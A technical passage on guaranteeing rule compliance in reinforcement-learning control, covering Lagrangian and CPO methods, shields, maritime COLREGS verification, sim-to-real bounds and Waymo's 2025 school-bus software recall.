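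They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the violation never increases from one update to the next, and a policy within the budget stays within it. The proof applies to an idealised algorithm that allows for the worst-case error in each estimate. That algorithm would again take very small steps, so the practical version uses a trust region instead, and its guarantee, like CPO's, allows some violation of the budget.

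### When training stops

During training, a rise in cost raises the multiplier, which changes the policy. This feedback normally ends with training. Engineers deploy the policy without the multiplier, so the policy keeps the trade-off that suited the training conditions.

In the first taxi example, training settles on a policy that passes a stopped bus when doing so saves more than 9 points. Suppose the taxi then moves to a district where buses stop for twice as long, so the savings range from 0 to 20 points. If the policy keeps the same threshold, it passes 5.5 buses per hundred trips instead of one. Further training would have raised the penalty to 18 points and brought the rate back within budget, but the penalty no longer updates once the taxi is deployed.

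Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, then keep updating the multipliers while the system operates. They prove that the long-run average meets the constraints with probability one, if some policy can meet them with a margin and the system's measurements are accurate on average. But the average may take a very long time to meet the constraints, and the guarantee permits any number of violations before then.

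Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to a policy that adapts to new tasks without retraining. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. The system multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ × predicted cost), rescales the probabilities and updates λ after every episode. This reduced the average cost in all five test environments but also reduced the final reward in four. They state that the method does not guarantee meeting the budget.

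Such a multiplier starts at zero and rises only after an episode has exceeded the budget, so a taxi would have to break the rule before the multiplier had any effect. The predicted cost also covers only the next step, so for a taxi approaching a bus too fast to stop, it would be zero until the taxi was about to pass. Even then, the factor exp(−λ × predicted cost) is above zero for any finite λ, so an illegal pass becomes less likely but not impossible.

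Policies trained with CPO or its variants have the same gap. Their constraints determine which updates are accepted during training but play no part in choosing an action on the road. The deployed network turns each state into probabilities over actions, and the taxi carries out the chosen action without first checking it against the rule.

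## Shields that block forbidden actions

A *shield* adds this missing check. It uses a formal rule and a model of the surroundings to check each action, and allows the action only if the vehicle can still keep the rule afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the basic construction. This shield has to prevent every violation, in training as well as in use, so it has no budget for violations.

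### From a rule to a shield

The construction has four steps:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, which reads what happens at each step and moves to an error state when the system breaks the rule. For the school bus rule, the automaton with three conditions (no duty, waiting and violated) would do.
2. Write an *abstraction* of the environment. This coarse model has a finite number of states and covers everything the environment might do next, however unlikely. It can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule, such as the taxi's destination.
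3. Combine the two into a game. At each turn the environment chooses what happens, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
4. Work backwards from the lost positions. Mark every position from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The unmarked positions form the *winning region*, and the shield permits only actions that stay inside it.

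The winning region is the largest feasible region of the modelled problem, so a permitted action always leaves another permitted action at the next step (recursive feasibility). Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

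The method works for *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. The bus rule is a safety property because the taxi breaks it as soon as it passes the bus. "The taxi eventually reaches its destination" is not one, because no finite record can prove that the taxi never will. A basic shield can therefore stop the taxi from breaking the bus rule but cannot ensure that it reaches its destination.

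### A car at a stop line

A car is d cells from a stop line it must not cross. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step, the car changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed.

The backward computation starts from the positions beyond the line. A car at the line (d = 0) with speed 2 can slow only to 1, so it must cross, and the computation marks this state as lost. From every other state the car can avoid both the lost state and the positions beyond the line, so the computation stops. The table shows the new speeds the shield permits.

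| Distance | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

At distance 2 and speed 1, the shield forbids accelerating. Accelerating would move the car two cells, exactly to the line, which breaks no rule. But the car would then have speed 2, and its next move would take it across.

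The same holds if the line is behind a parked school bus and applies only while the bus's red lights flash. Because the lights may come on at any step, the shield still forbids accelerating at distance 2 and speed 1, even if they rarely come on at that moment.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield they computed never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six. This limit follows from the valve rule and the flow limits, and did not have to be written into the specification.

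### Masking, replacing and projecting

Engineers can connect a shield to a policy in several ways. One is *masking*, which gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. At distance 2 and speed 1, the policy would choose between speeds 0 and 1. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that several common algorithms have versions that do.

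In *replacing*, the policy chooses freely and the shield swaps any forbidden action for a permitted one. This also works with a finished policy whose designers never planned for a shield. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked permitted one, which changes the policy's behavior less than a fixed substitute would.

*Projecting* picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, and suits continuous actions such as acceleration. If the policy proposes 2 m/s² and the highest safe value is 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply projection to robots with strict limits on velocity and contact force. Their method uses a formula to calculate the permitted set from the current state of the robot's low-level controller, so the robot does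 not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

### What the theorem assumes

Suppose the abstraction allows for every sequence of events that can really occur, and the system starts in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run of the shielded system then satisfies the specification and that the shield always has at least one action to permit. This holds because each permitted action keeps the system in the winning region, where no state violates the rule.

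This argument does not depend on the policy, its reward, its training data or how often any event occurs, so an untrained network that acts at random has the same guarantee as a skilled driver. The earlier taxi exceeded its budget when it moved to a district with more school buses, but a shielded taxi's guarantee would still hold there as long as each encounter stayed within the abstraction.

The guarantee does depend on other conditions, and each can fail for the car at the stop line.

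| Premise | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The model covers everything that can happen | At distance 1 and speed 2 the car brakes on a wet road but does not slow down, so it moves two cells and crosses |
| The specification matches the law | The designer put the line beside the front of the bus instead of behind it |
| The sensors report the true state | At distance 2 and speed 1 the car measures a distance of 3, so the shield permits accelerating |
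| A legal action is always available | An engineer switches the shield on when the car is already at the line with speed 2 |
| The shield runs in time | The car moves before the shield has finished its computation |

Koenighofer and colleagues likewise point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

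In the original construction, a wrong model can also disable the shield. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so when the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won for the system. Every action then leads to a won position, and the shield blocks nothing from that moment on. The software can detect the mismatch, though, and an engineer could use this to trigger a fallback such as an emergency stop.

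Time is less of a problem when engineers compute the shield in advance and the vehicle only looks up the answer. Alshiekh and colleagues needed two seconds or less to compute the shields for their grid worlds, a simple simulated car and the water tank. Larger models take more computation. Koenighofer and colleagues report methods that can handle billions of states but warn that real applications may have far more.

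Someone also has to write the model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute the limited use of shields to the effort of writing one and to a lack of convenient software. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects shields to standard training tools, but it generates the model only for a family of small grid worlds. Users have to supply their own for anything else.

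### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that allows for every conceivable event may find no action to permit. A delivery drone, for instance, cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. A *probabilistic shield* instead uses a model with probabilities and permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

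risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ over the remaining steps. Designers usually fix a number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk per step can approach certainty over an endless future.

Koenighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package among buildings. At each step, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With a threshold of 0%, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With 3% or 5%, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls, and learned faster than a drone with no shield.

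However, the threshold does not cap the risk of a whole trip, because m(s′) is calculated as if the system will act as safely as possible from the next step on. Suppose a trip has four steps, the threshold is 10%, and at each step the taxi can choose a riskless action or one with a 10% chance of a violation. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the taxi could avoid all risk afterwards. If no violation occurs, the shield permits the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A taxi that takes the risk every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of a violation.

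Koenighofer and colleagues describe this weakness with a similar example but still favour the design. A shield that tracked past risks would be hard to compute and would block actions because of dangers that had already passed. In other problems, a shield that never allowed the risky action could leave no action at all.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do keep track of risk. Their policy observes a running budget for the expected future cost, and a learned function, the *critic*, estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action. If the policy's proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that the critic rates safest. Suppose the taxi has a budget of 0.02 violations left, its proposal has an expected cost of 0.05 and the safest action has an expected cost of 0.01. Without discounting, the shield then uses the safest action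 with probability 0.75, since

0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.02.

This method needs no model of the environment, but its bound on cost during training depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are. It also controls only expected cost, as a CMDP does, so it can permit actions that a classic shield would block. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy within a budget of 0.5 takes such an action half the time.

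### Building the constraint into the policy

A shield is an extra component that has to work at every step. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the constraint into the policy network instead. For example, a policy might choose a car's acceleration based on the car's speed and the slope of the road, with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The designer defines a buffer just below the limit, such as speeds from 45 to 50 km/h on slopes from 0% to 5%. If the car never gains speed inside the buffer, it cannot cross the limit.

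An ordinary network might behave well at every tested point in the buffer but badly somewhere between them. Bouvier and colleagues therefore force the network to be *affine* inside the buffer, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the car also responds in an affine way, its acceleration is highest at one of the buffer's four corners, so the designer needs to check only those.

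Real dynamics are not exactly affine, so let ε be an upper bound on the error of an affine approximation to them inside the buffer. The theorem requires the speed to fall at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner, which allows for an error of up to ε at the corners and up to ε inside. If this condition holds, a car that starts below the limit stays below it.

They tested the idea on a simulated moving cart that has to balance a pole. Within a certain range of tilt, the pole must not rotate further outwards. Their policy met the condition at every corner of the buffer and reached the maximum reward after 1,180 episodes. A standard policy with the same penalties also reached the maximum reward but never met the condition throughout the buffer.

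The theorem covers a single affine constraint in an environment without randomness. The estimate of ε from sampled data must not be too low, and the buffer must be wide enough that the system cannot cross it in one time step. The action must also directly affect the rate at which the constrained quantity changes. A car's pedals do this for speed, but they affect the distance to a stop line only through speed. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), by the same researchers, extends the method to constraints of that kind, again for deterministic systems. Neither theorem would cover a car on a road where grip varies at random.

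### Collision rules at sea

Krasowski and Althoff (2024) applied masking to real traffic law in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGS), ships on a collision course both turn right if they are meeting head-on. If their paths cross or one is overtaking the other, one gives way and the other, the *stand-on* vessel, keeps its course and speed. If the ship that should give way fails to do so, the stand-on vessel must make a last-minute manoeuvre.

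Krasowski and Althoff wrote these duties in temporal logic. The rule for the stand-on vessel, for example, is

□( keep → (no_turning U ¬keep) ).

A ship with a duty to keep course must not turn until that duty ends. Under the chosen settings, a ship that has to give way must make a clear turn of at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds and be off the collision course within 200 seconds. The emergency rule ranks above all the others.

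They proved that a chart with six states represents these rules and their ranking. In each state, software works out the permitted actions. A stand-on vessel may only hold its course. For a vessel that must give way, the software predicts that the other ship will hold its course, searches through sequences of turns and accelerations, and permits only actions that begin a successful manoeuvre. It also computes every position that the other ship could reach within the next three minutes. If the vessel's present course leads into any of those positions, an emergency controller takes over.

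The experiment used a simulated container ship 175 metres long that made one decision every ten seconds. Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 critical encounters and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. They also extracted 49 encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the American coast. They trained three kinds of policy, each with ten random seeds and three million steps per seed:

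- a baseline, with penalties for collisions but none for breaking the COLREGS
- a rule-reward policy, with an added penalty meant to encourage compliance
- a verified policy, which had the same penalty and could choose only permitted actions

They then tested the first two both with and without verification.

| Policy | Verification in the test | Goal reached, constructed | Violations per encounter, constructed | Goal reached, recorded | Violations per encounter, recorded |
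|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 86.8% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | No | 90.7% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.82 |
| Baseline | Yes | 44.0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
| Verified in training | Yes | 86.3% | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

No ship collided or broke an encounter rule in any test with verification on. When verification was off, the rule-reward policy collided in 2.85% of the constructed encounters, even though its training had penalised both collisions and rule-breaking.

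When Krasowski and Althoff added verification only after training, the rule-reward policy's success rate in the constructed encounters fell from 90.7% to 47.6%. The policy trained with verification reached its goal in 86.3% of them. They think a distribution shift is the likely cause of the drop. The permitted manoeuvres took the ship into situations that were rare or absent in training, and the policy had not learned to get back on course from them. On the recorded encounters, which were less critical, late verification reduced the rule-reward policy's success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

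A shield can therefore cause its own distribution shift. In this experiment, the shift reduced performance but not compliance, because the verification did not depend on the policy.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no traffic signs, separation zones or fixed obstacles.
- There are exactly two ships, both under engine power.
- The controlled ship moves as its mathematical model predicts.
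- The system observes the other ship's state without error.
- No collision rule applies at the start.

The limit of two ships comes from the law. With three, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn away from another, and the COLREGS don't specify which duty takes priority. Krasowski and Althoff say that nobody can develop formal verification for such cases until the regulations fill this gap.

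Two further gaps affect even encounters between two ships. The COLREGS do not define what it means to minimise the risk of collision in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff designed a plausible manoeuvre but could not verify it. Their proof treats the emergency rule as satisfied whenever the emergency controller is in command, which was about 6% of time steps for the policy trained with verification on the constructed encounters. They therefore observed no collisions in testing but did not prove that none can occur. They also tuned the time limits by hand and did not prove that a lawful manoeuvre always exists.

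Later work on ships has mostly used other methods. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for encounters in which the current policy breaks a rule and train it on them. This made compliance more consistent, again with two vessels, but they claim no guarantee in the abstract. According to *Sim2Sea* (2026), most research that combines ship control with navigation still encourages compliance through the reward.

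### What a shield costs

The verified ship needed 647 seconds on average for a constructed encounter, compared with 544 for the rule-reward ship without verification. Some of this delay comes from obeying the rules. A shield can also cause delay that the law does not require, because it guards against everything its model allows. If the model includes physically impossible movements by other road users, the taxi will wait for dangers that cannot arise. A more precise model reduces this caution but is more likely to exclude something that does happen. Designers can also build a shield for a range of possible models, which usually makes it more cautious.

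A shield also needs a fallback for states outside the winning region. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. In TempestPy, a masking shield permits the actions with the lowest risk when none meets the threshold. These fallbacks are sensible, but the guarantee no longer applies. Stopping can also obstruct others, as happened when Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. If no shield exists for a specification, the practical solution according to Koenighofer and colleagues is to lower the safety requirements, but an engineer isn't allowed to do that when a statute sets them.

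A policy trained with a shield may never learn the rule that the shield enforces. When the shield replaces a forbidden action, the designer has to decide how to score the action that the policy proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The policy can receive a penalty, which teaches it to avoid the action but does not guarantee that it always will. Or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned, in which case training does not discourage forbidden actions and the policy may propose them indefinitely. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under both options.

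If a fault disables the shield, the vehicle is left with a policy that has always relied on it. Training with masking raises the same concern, because the policy never tries a forbidden action and so never encounters the consequences. Krasowski and Althoff never tested the policy trained with verification after turning verification off, so we can't tell from their results how serious this problem is.

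## How changed conditions lead to violations

A guarantee can fail even when every component of the taxi works as designed, because it rests on assumptions about the world, such as a set of transition probabilities or a maximum braking force, that can stop being true. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) models a simulator and a production environment that have the same states, actions and costs but may differ in their starting states and transition probabilities. Streets can differ from a simulator in other ways too. For example, a sensor can misreport the state, or a legislature can change what counts as a violation.

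### What each kind of change breaks

The table lists five kinds of change and what each does to two groups of guarantees.

| Change | Example | Limit on average cost | Feasible region or shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rain halves the braking force | The average used the old transition probabilities | The model assumed stronger brakes |
| Mix of situations | The taxi meets more stopped buses per trip | The average used the old frequencies | Still valid if every encounter fits the model |
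| Sensing | Low sun hides the red lights | The policy receives inputs it never trained on | The check uses the wrong state |
| Other people's reactions | Drivers cut in ahead of a cautious taxi | The transition probabilities include the drivers' old habits | Fails if the model excluded the new behaviour |
| Effects of the deployment | Pedestrians learn that the taxis always stop and step out sooner | The average assumed that people behave as they did before the taxis came | Fails if the model excluded the new behaviour |

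Most results for trained policies belong in the column on average cost. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods, CPO's bound on each update and the scores in benchmark tables all describe C(π) in the training environment. If that environment changes, the assumption they share no longer holds.

Shields and separate limits for each district still hold when only the mix of situations changes, but both can fail when the encounters themselves change.

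If a sensing error makes the software miss the red lights, the software also fails to record the violation. Even a correct detection can come too late. If a taxi travelling at 20 m/s recognises the lights half a second later than it did in the simulator, it covers another 10 metres before it brakes, so it needs 35 metres to stop on a dry road instead of 25.

A simulator can only imitate how other road users behave. If a human driver cuts in ahead of the taxi, the distance to the nearest obstacle can suddenly shrink from 40 metres to 15. This may put the taxi outside its feasible region even though it did not choose a wrong action. The ship experiment by Krasowski and Althoff also depended on how others behave, because the software searched for manoeuvres assuming that the other ship would hold its course.

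Changes caused by deployment are the hardest to test for, because they begin only after launch. People adapt to the taxis, and the taxis meet each other more often as the fleet grows. The company also keeps updating the software around the policy. A new version of the traffic predictor, for example, changes the environment for the component that decides when to wait for a bus.

### How far an average can move

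Suppose the same policy runs in a simulator and on a street, with the same starting states and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ε between the two. The largest such difference for a given state and action is the *total variation distance* between the two next-state distributions.

To bound the change in expected cost, imagine one run in each environment. As long as the two runs have matched so far, we can pair them so that they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The chance that they have separated by step t is therefore at most tε. After that, one run might cost 1 per step and the other nothing, so the expected cost of step t differs by at most tε. With discounting, the total difference is

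|C_street(π) − C_sim(π)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · tε = γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the formula allows expected cost to change by up to 9.9 when ε is 0.001 and by up to 99 when ε is 0.01. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so at ε = 0.01 the formula rules out almost nothing, even though each transition probability differs by at most one percentage point between the two environments.

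The formula slightly overstates the worst case, because tε can exceed one and a probability can't. In the true worst case, nothing ever goes wrong in the simulator, but on the street the system has a chance ε at each step of entering a permanent fault with a cost of 1 per step. Its expected cost then rises from zero to about 9 for ε = 0.001 and to about 50 for ε = 0.01. Most changes do far less harm. If the street differs from the simulator only in how often pigeons land on the road, the number of illegal passes may not change.

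The bus rule requires undiscounted costs, which make the bound looser. Over a trip of 12,000 decisions, the terms tε add up to about 72 million times ε, so guaranteeing that the expected cost changes by no more than 0.01 would require an ε of about one in seven billion. Nobody could measure a street's transition probabilities that precisely. According to Tangri and Calliess, deployment decisions currently rely on unquantified judgement or on trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt.

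A bound can be tighter if the effects of a change are smooth. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lemma of this kind:

P(violation) ≤ α + Lδ.

Here α is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, δ is the size of the change and L measures how sensitive violations are to it. The lemma requires the transition probabilities and the cost to change gradually with the conditions, which may not hold for a hard rule. For example, suppose a taxi always brakes fully from 20 m/s, starting exactly 25 metres before a line it must not cross. If its brakes deliver 8 m/s², it always stops at the line. If they deliver 7.9 m/s², it needs about 25.3 metres, so the probability of a violation jumps from 0 to 1. The same jump occurs however slightly the deceleration falls below 8 m/s², so no finite value of L is large enough.

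### The same car on a wet road

Suppose rain halves the available braking from 8 to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the stopping distance becomes

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres,

twice the distance on a dry road. The largest feasible region shrinks from d ≥ v²/16 to d ≥ v²/8. At this speed, every state between 25 and 50 metres from the obstacle is now lost, but a check computed for the dry road still accepts it.

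At 30 metres, for example, the dry-road reachability value is −5, which means five metres to spare. The correct value on the wet road is +20, so the car is already twenty metres short. If it holds its speed until the dry-road boundary at 25 metres and then brakes fully, it reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. Until the impact, the cost is zero, and every action has passed the check. A barrier function or shield built on the dry-road braking limit fails in the same way.

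How well a policy trained in a simulator follows the rules in rain depends on how much rain the simulator included. Suppose it rained on one training trip in a hundred and the policy never learned to leave more room on wet roads. If it breaks a rule once on every wet trip and never on a dry one, it averages 0.01 violations per trip, which exactly meets a budget of 0.01. In a week of continuous rain, the average rises to 1 violation per trip.

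A designer could assume 4 m/s² from the start, but the taxi would keep twice the necessary distance on every dry day. The assumption also fails if ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 100 metres.

### An event missing from the shield's model

One event outside its model can be enough to void a shield's guarantee. The earlier car at the stop line moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1. Its shield assumed that the brakes always work. Now suppose that, once during the approach, the car may fail to slow down when told to. Working backwards again from the positions beyond the line gives these lost states:

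| Current speed | Lost distances if the brakes always work | Lost distances if they may fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 and 2 |

Suppose the car is 3 cells from the line at speed 1. The old shield lets it accelerate to speed 2, which brings it to distance 1. There the shield permits only braking to speed 1, which should bring the car exactly to the line. If the brakes fail, the car moves two cells and crosses the line, even though it took only permitted actions. A shield that accounted for possible brake failure would have forbidden the acceleration.

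The old shield's theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this car. How often the car crosses the line now depends on how often the brakes fail at the wrong moment, which the theorem doesn't limit. The designer can't solve this by adding every conceivable failure to the model. If the brakes may fail any number of times in a row, no moving car can be guaranteed to stay behind the line, and the shield can only prevent parked cars from moving. Someone has to decide which failures to include, and new conditions can make that decision wrong.

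Shields that use learned models depend on a statistical assumption. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) assume that the error in predicting the next state stays within a margin with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that if a safe action also exists at every step, the average share of steps with violations is at most δ. They set δ to 2%, which would still allow an average of 20 violations per thousand steps. The assumption may fail if training data cover extreme conditions poorly, and they warn that users may then have "false confidence" in the shield.

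### Experiments that change the conditions

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues gives the clearest figures for standard constrained methods. For each algorithm, they trained one policy for each combination of three diabetes settings and three age groups, using a single simulated patient per policy. The policies could not observe the traits in which new patients differed, such as insulin sensitivity.

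The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed within the target range. A second measure, the risk index, rises when blood sugar is dangerously low or high. Kwon and colleagues give two examples of the safety requirements, spending more than 80% of the time in range and keeping the risk index below 5. The table shows five of their eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
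|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS, a simplified trust-region method | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO, the projection method | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average on the training patients, but none met either on the new patients. With CPO, the time outside the target range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. PCPO did slightly better on the new patients, but its policies had already failed in training.

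Training on a single patient does little to prepare a policy for other patients, so the experiment is a severe test. Training episodes also lasted one simulated day while the tests lasted seven, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result shows that satisfying a constraint in training is weak evidence that a policy will satisfy it under new conditions. CUP, another constrained method, had the best scores on the training patients but fell below both requirements on the new ones.

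The shield in this study helped some policies much more than others. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95%. For those without a pump, it raised TRPO-Lag's by only 0.7 points, and their blood sugar fluctuated more with the shield than without it. In type 1 diabetes, PCPO's time in range stayed at about 35%. The shield chooses among actions that the policy considers likely, so it helps little when the policy is poor. Kwon and colleagues caution that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate its forecasts.

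Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested simulated robots under physics outside the range used in training. The robots had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without breaking a safety limit. In training, the researchers drew values for gravity, friction, mass and two other properties from the range 0.3 to 1.7. In the test, they drew values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. They trained every method with a cost limit of zero and gave the six existing methods the true values of the changed properties, which a real robot would have to infer.

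CPO and Sauté RL kept their violation rates low under the new conditions but earned less reward. The other existing methods varied widely and did not consistently balance reward and safety. In the diabetes study, by contrast, CPO failed the requirements on new patients. The results may have differed because the robots had trained under many different conditions and with a budget of zero, which encourages caution.

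Some experiments let the policy keep learning after the change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, they removed its front or back leg or repaired the robot. They ran a similar test on a robot with more legs, and a third test in which a robotic arm had to complete a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

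Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and retain what they had learned earlier. A policy that adapts to a robot's missing leg can lose its skill at controlling the robot once the leg is repaired. A taxi with this problem would have to relearn how to drive on dry roads after every wet winter, possibly violating the limits each time. The experiment was lenient because the learner had information about when each change happened and the constraint applied only on average.

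A small change can be enough. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests in small grid worlds where an agent learns a route in one layout and then has to navigate another. In one test, new obstacles block the route that was best in training. In the other, a gate that was always open in training stays closed until the third step. The agent has seen only one layout, so the paper treats even a single changed cell as a major shift.

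All of these experiments took place in simulators, and the experimenters chose how much to change.

### A software update and a school bus

NHTSA opened a first evaluation of Waymo's driverless taxis on 17 October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car in Georgia had failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop-arm out, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

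Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing dated 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it produced a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and it deployed this release widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The taxi then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop-arm was still out.

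Waymo found that the existing feature for priority vehicles caused this behaviour only after another part of the taxi's software, the prediction method, changed. The behaviour could therefore appear without any change to the street, the law or the buses. Earlier tests of the feature had used the old predictions, so they could not show how it would behave with the new ones.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued before the bus had folded back its stop-arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. The company began deploying a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November and reported no collisions.

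Waymo's fix was meant to stop the software from putting clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. In rulebook terms, Waymo corrected the ranking of two duties. According to Axios, the company believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations. That claim compares rates, so it could be true even if the taxis still sometimes broke the rule.

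### Violations after the fix

In a letter that NHTSA placed in its investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the updates.

An incident on 1 December clearly happened after the rollout. A taxi in Austin passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*.

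Waymo also tested two cars for four hours in a car park with seven school buses of different makes. The official who supplied the buses reported two or three more violations after the test, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. A car park lets engineers check how the software responds to different buses, but it leaves out most of the traffic around a bus on a street.

The best-documented case after the fix involved a different weakness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop-arms out, and the car stopped.

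The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who can advise the vehicle, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

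The software fix concerned the priority of staying still for a bus with active signals, which helps only if the system knows that the signals are active. In the earlier formula for the bus rule, the assistant's answer would set b, the proposition that a bus has stopped with its lights flashing, to false. The formula would then place no duty on the car, and a shield that relied on this answer would allow the car to pass. A human's answer is an input that can be wrong, like a sensor reading, so a guarantee has to allow for that person's errors.

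Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned how its cars responded to changed roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because they failed to recognise the zone. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to update the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. California's freeway ban followed in November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded lanes on faster roads, where a car might detect water that it could not safely cross and slow down without stopping.

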